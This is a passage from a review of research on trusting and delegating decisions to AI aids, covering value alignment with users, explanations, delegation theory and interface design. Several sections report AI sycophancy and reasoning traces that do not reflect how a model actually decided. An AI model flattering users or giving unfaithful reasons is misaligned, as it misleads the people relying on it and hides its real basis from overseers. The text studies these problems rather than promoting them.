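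Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. For each of six tasks, they chose which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. These tasks included apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and deciding which job applicants should advance. They also read five messages from friends who wanted advice, and could write back themselves or let an adviser draft a reply for them to edit.

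| Role | Refused every adviser | Fully aligned | Decision only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult on personal messages | 11% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| Consult on tasks affecting others | 13% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 27% | 38% | 32% | 29% |
| Send personal messages | 37% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Act on tasks affecting others | 40% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

The last three columns leave out refusals. Compared with the earlier dilemmas, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the reasons-only adviser towards the fully aligned one (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 20.6), but no adviser was reliably preferred. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome a different view when they make the decision themselves, and pay more attention to what an adviser would decide when they delegate it. If so, the fully aligned adviser should have done best when it would act alone,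 but in that case the three advisers did almost equally well. The shift may have happened because participants no longer saw a recommendation to agree or disagree with.

Participants' willingness to use any adviser at all changed much more. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about letting an adviser act. The difference between consulting and acting is the study's clearest result because both questions concerned the same six tasks. Many people evidently wanted to keep control even when they could choose an adviser whose decisions and reasons both matched their values.

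People with stronger priorities were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how far apart they had rated the competing values. The group with the smallest differences refused a draft 16% of the time, and the group with the largest refused 41% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that shared values may be least effective at persuading people who hold their values most firmly to accept help.

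All of these tasks were hypothetical, so no adviser sent an apology or rejected a job applicant. The new tasks also differed from the dilemmas in both their subject and what participants could see. The study therefore cannot show that people's preferred adviser changed because an adviser was given more authority.

### Whether explanations improve judgement

An explanation can change how much people rely on an aid by helping them distinguish good advice from bad (greater sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or by making them more willing to accept advice of any quality (a lower threshold). Only greater sensitivity improves people's judgment of the aid, but there is considerably stronger evidence that explanations lower the threshold.

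Many earlier studies had found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 74% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time by itself. Anything that made them accept more of its answers, even indiscriminately, would probably have raised their score.

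Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Accuracy was no higher, at 88%, when the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted.

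Explanations also did not improve overall accuracy in the other two tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, they improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, which may have made them wary of the AI.

Language models can now give much longer explanations, including reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models produce before an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested these explanations on five groups of 25 high school graduates. Participants judged a model's answers to eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were right.

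| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces persuaded them whether or not the answer was right. The figures only partly support this. People with the full trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and were correct as often as people who saw both sides. Their sensitivity (d′) works out at about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for people who saw both sides and 0.2 for people who saw only the answer.

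The two groups differed mainly in their threshold for accepting an answer. Readers of a full trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who read arguments for and against. Showing both sides would therefore be safer where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. However, each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the rise from 54% to 60% could be due to chance.

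People's preferences do not reliably show which explanations help them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats for a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they sometimes reported high trust but little willingness to check.

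### Doctors, estate agents and shoppers

Experts also respond to visible reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians assess AI answers to 315 medical cases. OpenAI's o3 model answered each case once with tools, such as literature search, and once without. The physicians did not know which version was which, and in 84% of cases they preferred the reasoning trace that showed tool use. Their most common reason was that it cited literature or guidelines.

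The physicians also ranked the two versions' final answers, along with one from the older GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. They put the version with tools first in 24% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 27% for the version without tools. This small difference is weak evidence of better judgement, because one answer had to come first even if all three were wrong, and the version with tools was right more often (in 35% of cases, compared with about 22%). The study also didn't test how physicians ranked the same answers with the traces hidden.

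Explanations can also make people more willing to delegate. *Please Take Over* reports that estate agents were more willing to leave apartment valuations to an AI system when its workings were explainable. In *When Interfaces "Act for You"*, a study of 72 people using shopping assistants, an assistant that acted on their behalf saved time but reduced their trust and sense of control. Both fell less when the assistant previewed and explained its actions, although the preview may have mattered more than the explanation.

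A short explanation may have no effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 Reddit users saw an AI assistant with or without a brief rationale. The rationale had no reliable effect on any of six judgements of the assistant. In the triage experiment with civilians, trust barely depended on whether an explanation appeared automatically or only when they clicked a button.

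Deng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, registered a plan for a larger experiment with 1,000 to 1,500 people. The experiment varies whether a shopping agent explains itself and whether it seems human, then has participants play a trust game with it. The main outcomes are people's trust in the agent and their impressions of it. The design can test whether explanations make people trust an agent more, but not whether that trust is warranted.

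### Reasons for moral judgements

When a question has no agreed answer, researchers cannot count how often an explanation leads people to accept a wrong answer, but they can test whether people notice faults in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 800 people, run by several of the researchers who later did the birthday-party study. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the AI's reasons for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and added one kind of error to the rest.

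Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that included an invented detail, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of sound explanations. Confident wording reduced detection from 47% to 41% without changing how much people trusted the AI.

People's trust correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). This does not prove that agreement made them careless, because noticing an error could also have led them to reject the verdict. People who noticed an error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it and 3.23 for those who saw sound reasoning. Reasons can therefore help people judge an aid if they notice the errors in those reasons.

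Omissions matter especially for shared values. Triage software that favours one unit could justify its choice by describing a soldier's injuries and never mention his unit. Each statement might be true, and a medic who agreed with the choice would have little reason to look for omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* also found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning of the six AI models it examined.

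A model may give a complete and sensible argument for a decision it reached in some other way. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models' reasoning, describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour with ordinary questions. When the researchers asked separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument for each answer.

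The advice about Maya's party also shows how easily a model can give reasons for whichever option it is told to support. The language model GPT-5.5 wrote all the replies, following instructions to argue for each option from each value. It could use friendship to argue either for going to the party or for staying home. Likewise, a medic who approves of the reasons her software gives cannot tell from them alone whom it will evacuate next.

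## When shared values justify delegation

A medic who trusts triage software because it seems to share her priorities may still be wrong to let it decide. Whether she should delegate depends on how closely its priorities match hers, how good its judgement is, and how much harm it does when it departs from what she wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) developed a formal theory of this choice. They point out that people already delegate to agents whose interests differ from their own. For example, a client would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but can still be better off hiring one who is good enough.

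### Beliefs, values and reach

In the theory, a principal decides whether to let an agent make a decision for her. She considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options open to it. She is uncertain about all three.

The simplest case involves only beliefs. The world is in one of several states, and the principal assigns a probability to each. The agent's beliefs depend on the state, so a principal who is unsure of the state is also unsure what the agent believes. In an example adapted from the paper, a medic thinks a soldier has a 50% chance of bleeding. Software would put the chance at 80% if he is bleeding and 10% if he isn't. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If the medic decides alone, the expected value is 0. The software would choose correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1.

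Herrmann and colleagues say that a principal "values" an agent if, in every possible decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself. In 2021, Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved what this requires when the two share the same goals. The principal must "totally trust" the agent:

E_π[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

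If the medic totally trusts the software, then on learning that it expects at least ten soldiers to survive under some plan, she would expect at least ten to survive too. If she would expect only eight, she does not totally trust it, and there is some decision she should make herself rather than delegate to it.

### Why delegating everything is so demanding

When values can differ too, the condition becomes stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, a principal values an agent if and only if the agent shares every preference between acts that she would have if she learned exactly what it believes and wants. The agent can still assign different numerical values to outcomes than she does.

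Their proof shows why a single disagreement is enough to rule out delegating every problem. Suppose the software would evacuate a member of the medic's unit before a more badly injured stranger, and the medic would not, even if she knew everything it believes. Someone could then construct a problem in which these are the only two options and the choice matters only if the software has exactly these beliefs and values. Delegating that problem can only make her worse off. If she agrees to delegate every problem, she must delegate this one too, however often the software is right about others.

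The theory assumes that the principal and the agent both consistently maximise expected utility, which people and AI systems often don't do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the result is still a useful minimum, because delegating everything to an opaque system would be even harder to justify than delegating it to a perfectly rational one.

Limiting the decisions makes the condition much easier to meet. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. An overcautious agent forecasts a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when dry weather is certain. At a price of 0.5, the agent would bet only when it was going to rain, for an average gain of 0.25, while she would expect to gain nothing by betting alone. At 0.9, the agent would never bet, even though she could infer from a 60% forecast that rain was certain.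 She still loses nothing by delegating, because she would refuse that bet without the forecast. She can safely delegate all bets on rain to this agent, even though she would sometimes disagree with its decisions.

### When one kind of decision is worth delegating

A simple example with invented numbers shows how accuracy and values trade off. A person decides rightly 70% of the time, where the right decision is the one that best serves her own priorities. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so deciding for herself is worth 0.70 on average. An aid shares her goals in 90% of cases and is then right 95% of the time. If its decisions in the other 10% are worth nothing, delegation yields:

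0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

She should delegate. But if the aid does harm in those other cases, at a cost of 5 each, delegation yields:

0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.355

She should now make the decision herself. The two choices are equally good when the loss in each such case is 1.55, because (0.855 − 0.70) ÷ 0.1 = 1.55.

The same arithmetic gives the share of cases in which an aid must share her goals before delegation pays:

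| Loss in each case where goals differ | Aid that is otherwise 95% accurate | Aid that is otherwise always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| 1.55 | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.4% |

An aid's greater accuracy makes up for a difference between its values and the user's only when the possible loss is small. Someone who delegates every kind of decision cannot limit that loss, so she needs an aid whose values match hers almost perfectly.

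She can do better if she knows where the aid's goals differ from hers. If she decides those 10% of cases herself and gets 70% of them right, the average is 0.855 + 0.07 = 0.925, regardless of how much harm the aid would have done in them. If the aid decided everything, the average would be only 0.90 even if it were perfectly accurate and did no harm in those cases. But a medic with nine casualties who is right only 30% of the time should delegate everything, even if the aid causes a loss of 5 in each case where their goals differ. Delegating would then average 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355, compared with 0.30 for deciding alone.

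In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before choosing whether to open the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would gain her 2.33 on average. But he has a private stake in opening the box, which makes it worth 4 more to him than to her half the time and 3 less the other half. His choices then gain her only 1.92 on average, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

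Access to more options can matter even if two people think alike and want the same thing. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes, while Bob can choose from those three and two more that always pay. A box chosen at random earns an average of 0.67 for Alice and 1.90 for Bob, so she would gain by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23. Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, but it leads to the same choices in both examples. Triage software might find a free operating theatre that the medic doesn't know about, but it might also have options that could do more damage than any of hers.

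To apply this analysis, a person needs to estimate an aid's accuracy and values. Herrmann and colleagues suggest delegating some decisions, making others oneself, and comparing the results. They warn that this trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. A medic cannot risk soldiers' lives to learn her software's values, so she is likely to consider how often its recommendations match her own judgment.

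### Software that agrees with everyone

Agreement is weak evidence of shared values if an aid would have agreed with anything. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes social sycophancy, such as too much praise, from substantive sycophancy, in which a model's judgement shifts with the user's. It cites research in which models moved towards users' stated political and subjective views. Substantive sycophancy is the greater problem for delegation, because a medic whose software repeats her opinion learns little about what the software would do without knowing that opinion.

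Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to share her values and agree with her 90% of the time, or to agree with whatever she says. Ten agreements in a row have a 35% chance with the first kind of aid and are certain with the second, so seeing them should lower her probability that the aid shares her values from 50% to 26%. The same ten agreements would almost rule out an aid that agreed with her only by chance, half the time.

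In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. When Reddit users had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, in one of which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the AI more.

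An aid that knows its user may be especially prone to sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected or challenged the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were fictional, but the result should concern anyone who builds aids from personal profiles, because a description of what a medic values can also indicate what she would like to hear.

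The best reply to this objection is that people may take flattery into account. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI made 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart. A more sycophantic version had a weaker effect but did not drive them apart either. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some bias and still learn from the AI's arguments.

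Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding on trust, but they compared a sycophantic AI with one that did not take the user's side, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with extreme sycophancy. People may like some validation without wanting ever more of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also notes that the effect of agreement on trust depends on the task and how the AI expresses it.

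This reply works better for advice than for delegation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants read the arguments and made the decisions themselves, so they could discount what they read. When a medic delegates, nobody corrects for the software's bias before it acts. Agreement is more informative if the software gives its answer before it receives the medic's opinion of the case.

### Trust that depends on the right thing

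Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a stricter test than agreement. They argue that trusting an AI always means trusting it to keep to some "contract", a stated or implied expectation of how it will behave. The AI is trustworthy for that contract if it can keep to it. A person's trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the AI's ability to keep to the contract would change the person's trust.

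Their example is a program with a polished interface. Good interfaces and accurate predictions often go together, since a company with a large budget may produce both. But a user who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the program never makes a mistake. Trust can therefore be calibrated, meaning at the right level, without being warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) similarly notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

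Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in an AI, changing how trustworthy the AI is, and measuring their trust again. Researchers could adapt this test to values by changing the priority that triage software follows without changing its medical accuracy, its manner or how often it agrees with the medic. If the medic's trust stayed the same, it did not depend on the software's priorities.

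To calibrate her trust to an aid's values, a medic would first need a precise contract, such as "it ranks casualties by their chance of survival, whatever their unit", because "it shares my values" is too vague to test. She would then need a good estimate of how often the aid departs from the contract and how much each departure loses. Suppose she believes that the aid in the earlier example shares her goals in 98% of cases, but it does so in only 90%. If each case where it doesn't share them loses 5, she expects delegation to yield 0.83 when it actually yields 0.355, so she delegates a decision she should have kept.

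Such errors are hard to detect with a few tests. An aid that departs from her goals in 10% of cases has a 28% chance of showing no departure in 12 randomly chosen cases, and a 4% chance in 30. Jacovi and colleagues emphasise that trust based on an AI's past behaviour is really trust in the evaluation, and that the test cases have to resemble the ones the AI will face, including any in which priorities conflict.

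She could also base her trust on the aid's reasoning, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. For this, she must understand how the aid actually decides, rather than just have a plausible explanation, and find that the process matches her idea of a good one.

### Values that an aid should not copy

If a medic favours her own unit and the software reliably does the same, her trust in it to do so is warranted, even if that priority is unjust. A wounded soldier from another unit would want the software to ignore which unit he belongs to, and he cannot trust it to do that. Shared values are therefore a stronger reason to delegate when the user bears the consequences, as with decisions about her own savings, than when other people do.

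*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people are less likely to consider an AI's unfair decision unjust if they gain from it. People also trusted self-driving cars that protected their passengers more than ones that protected pedestrians. People who seem to trust an aid because it shares their values may sometimes approve of it because it favors them.

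Personal matching can add injustice even if the medic already tends to favour her unit. She might resist the temptation on the day, whereas software can apply the bias every time. A profile built from her choices also records the tendency whether she considers it loyalty or a failing.

A better reply is to let aids copy a user's personal priorities only where reasonable people disagree. An army could allow software to prioritise either the soldier closest to death or the one most likely to survive, but forbid it to favour a particular unit when the rules require neutrality. Someone has to decide which priorities are acceptable, and that is a value judgement, just like deciding how bad it is to miss a haemorrhage. The medic's own preference is not enough to justify the choice, because other people bear the risk.

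### Shared values without competence

Shared values may also lead people to trust an aid that isn't good enough. Everett and colleagues note that an AI can be "ethically aligned yet unreliable", and they cite research in which people trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions or distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians. In the arithmetic above, an aid that always shared the user's goals but was right only 60% of the time would yield 0.60, less than the 0.70 she could get alone.

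There is some evidence that shared values can lead people to overtrust an adviser. Li and Xu's participants preferred advisers with similar values even for factual problems, but they knew nothing about the advisers' accuracy. Twyman and colleagues' students had seen how accurate each adviser was, and they were no more forgiving of inaccurate advice when the adviser shared their values. Overtrust therefore seems most likely when people have little evidence of an adviser's competence.

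It is safer to judge an aid's capabilities and values separately, and require enough of both, than to exclude values from trust altogether. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people should rely on AI because of its objective capabilities. He treats trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is, which is high when the AI needs little monitoring, and separates it from expectations of goodwill or moral character. Excluding values would prevent a likeable aid from getting credit for skills it lacks, but it would also leave the priorities software uses to rank casualties unexamined.

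### Alternatives to delegation

The theory and tests described above concern whether a person should trust an aid with a decision. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this question is often too narrow. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in foggy weather as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter her, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool deserved her trust on the question of distance, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked a more experienced hiker.

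Following the tool is what Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit call a second-order strategy, a way of deciding how to decide. Others include adopting a rule and taking small, reversible steps. Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust is useful in "small-world" problems, where people can list the goals, options and possible consequences. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown, and nobody can say what advice would have been correct. A person's preferences may also change as she decides, partly because of the AI. Benk and Sokol want people and AI to work out together what is uncertain, which options exist and which strategy suits the problem. They consider this joint work necessary for bidirectional alignment, the mutual adjustment of people and AI.

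This is a serious criticism of the decision theory, which takes the principal's values as fixed and needs a number for every outcome. The break-even loss of 1.55 doesn't help a medic who cannot say how much worse one soldier's death would be than another's. If she has not settled whether to prioritize the soldier closest to death or the one most likely to survive, the software has no preference of hers to match. Evacuating one soldier and then reassessing the rest may be wiser than delegating the whole list.

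However, the hiker's story supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The tool gave weight to distance, while a hiker in a storm would probably care more about shelter. She might have noticed this difference in values if she had asked whether the tool shared her priorities as well as whether it measured paths correctly. Benk and Sokol say that trust is relevant and that they object only to its use as a general-purpose framework. They present no experiment in which attention to trust made people and AI work together less effectively.

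People also need to trust an AI that helps to define the problem instead of choosing the answer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on economic research to explain how an adviser can steer a decision by revealing only some of what it knows. An AI that selects which options to present has the same power. If software lists three ways to divide the helicopter seats and leaves out a fourth, the medic can choose freely among the three but may never learn about the other. She makes the final decision, but she still has to trust the software's judgement of which options were worth considering.

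## Designing aids that earn the right amount of trust

The designers of triage software decide what a medic sees, when she sees it and what she can change afterwards. Those choices can help her follow good advice and reject bad advice, or just make her like the software more. To tell the difference, researchers need a measure of reliance that accounts for whether the advice was right.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

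Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that many researchers now use. A person answers alone, sees the aid's advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed, and calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the aid's answer when the aid was right and she was wrong.
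- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the aid was wrong.

Suppose a medic and her software disagree about whether each of 100 soldiers is bleeding. Only two answers are possible, so in each case either the medic or the software is right.

| | She switches | She keeps her answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right, medic wrong | 45 | 15 | 60 |
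| Software wrong, medic right | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Her relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 30/40, also 75%. Her final judgment is correct for 75 soldiers, compared with 60 if she had always followed the software and 40 if she had always ignored it. She therefore meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the person and the aid together to do better than either would alone. A medic who switched in 75% of cases, whether or not the software was right, would be correct for only 55 soldiers.

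Leaving out the cases where the medic and the software agreed makes a large difference. Suppose they also agreed about another 100 soldiers and were right about 90 of them. Counting those cases would raise her rate of accepting right advice from 75% to 90%, even though she would have given the same answers without the software. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 10 still took the simpler approach, which ignores the person's first answer.

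Both rates are necessary because a single score can rise even when people don't get better at catching the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

Trust ratings cannot replace these rates. For *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing or payments. The researchers argue that trust should generally be moderate to high, and that someone who chooses "I trust it completely" may trust a system too much. The warning is sensible, but even moderate trust would be too much for a system that misidentified half the people it scanned. Participants had only watched short videos about the technology,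 and the researchers did not compare their ratings with how well it worked.

The measure also works only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a soldier is bleeding, and not for questions like which of two bleeding soldiers should fly out first. For those, researchers could ask the medic to state her priority in advance and count advice as right when it follows that priority. They would then learn whether the software helps her act on her own values when she is tired or has misread a case, but not whether her priority was good. The method would fail if she had not settled on a priority or changed her mind for a good reason.

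### Showing how well the aid performs

The most direct way to improve trust is to tell people how reliable the aid is, either in general or for the case in front of them. A confidence display does this for each case, for example by showing that the software is 70% sure. It can help only if the figure tends to be lower when the advice is wrong and people act on it. Raees and Papangelis include showing the AI's uncertainty in their list of methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

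Designers can also disclose an aid's limitations before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this on 418 people in the UK with no special training. Participants saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

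Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. A fifth group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. People given this disclosure rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, though not in every analysis. Their overall trust in the system did not reliably differ once the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants, such as their general inclination to trust AI.

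Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they had read. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%.

However, the set could explain a lot of this variation even if nobody responded to it. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw. People whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so the larger figure may greatly overstate how much people noticed.

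Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out which predictions were right. Designers could help by supplying that information. Triage software could tell medics what surgeons later found, including the haemorrhages it had missed, so that medics could base their trust on its record.

### Making people think first

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces a family of AI designs called cognitive forcing functions to these practices. These designs slow people down or make them commit to a view, so that they think about a problem before accepting an answer.

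Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a note of its confidence. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or answer alone first and then decide whether to change their answer.

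| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI into a mistake, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed and stayed well below the AI's 75%. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs therefore seem to have made people warier of good advice as well as bad, although accuracy rose more on the questions the AI got wrong than it fell on the others.

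When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could easily pick the one that most led people to rely on the AI when they shouldn't.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. Among those people, agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell significantly, from 77% to 57%. Among everyone else, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. But a significant fall in only one group doesn't show that the two groups responded differently. Both also improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

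Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If these findings hold, designers might achieve more by making advice quick to check. For example, a medic who can see the last ten minutes of a soldier's pulse beside the risk level can judge in seconds whether a loose sensor caused the alarm.

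Researchers may also overestimate how well people use aids in ordinary work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the advice, because the measure requires a first answer. But answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and few products require it. Participants in 20 of the studies were also novices. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) notes that researchers have yet to evaluate many reliance interventions thoroughly with real users.

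A 30-second wait matters little when someone is choosing a substitute for rice, but a medic who had to wait that long for each of nine casualties would lose four and a half minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, which requires software that can identify those cases.

### Letting people confirm, undo or adjust

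Another approach is to change what happens after the aid reaches an answer. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) built a system that recognises medicines and records when someone takes them. Participants used three versions with empty or placebo containers. The first asked them to confirm each entry, the second recorded it automatically but let them undo it, and the third did everything itself and offered no routine way to undo an entry.

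Of the 32 people who tried all three versions, 17 liked automatic recording with undo best, 12 preferred confirmation and 3 preferred full automation. Ratings out of 5 followed a similar pattern:

| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
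| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

The fully automatic version interrupted people least, but they were less satisfied with it than with the other two. Trust differed much less between versions than the sense of control did, which fits earlier findings that people may keep a decision for themselves even when they trust the aid. The study can't show whether people objected to the automation or to the missing undo button, because the fully automatic version differed from the second in both respects. A fourth version, fully automatic but easy to reverse, would help separate the two explanations.

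Interviews with 11 older adults revealed a good reason to prefer full automation. Some had poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands, so pressing a button to confirm every pill was another burden. Letting each person choose how much to confirm would suit such a group better than any fixed setting, provided they understand what the system will do without confirmation.

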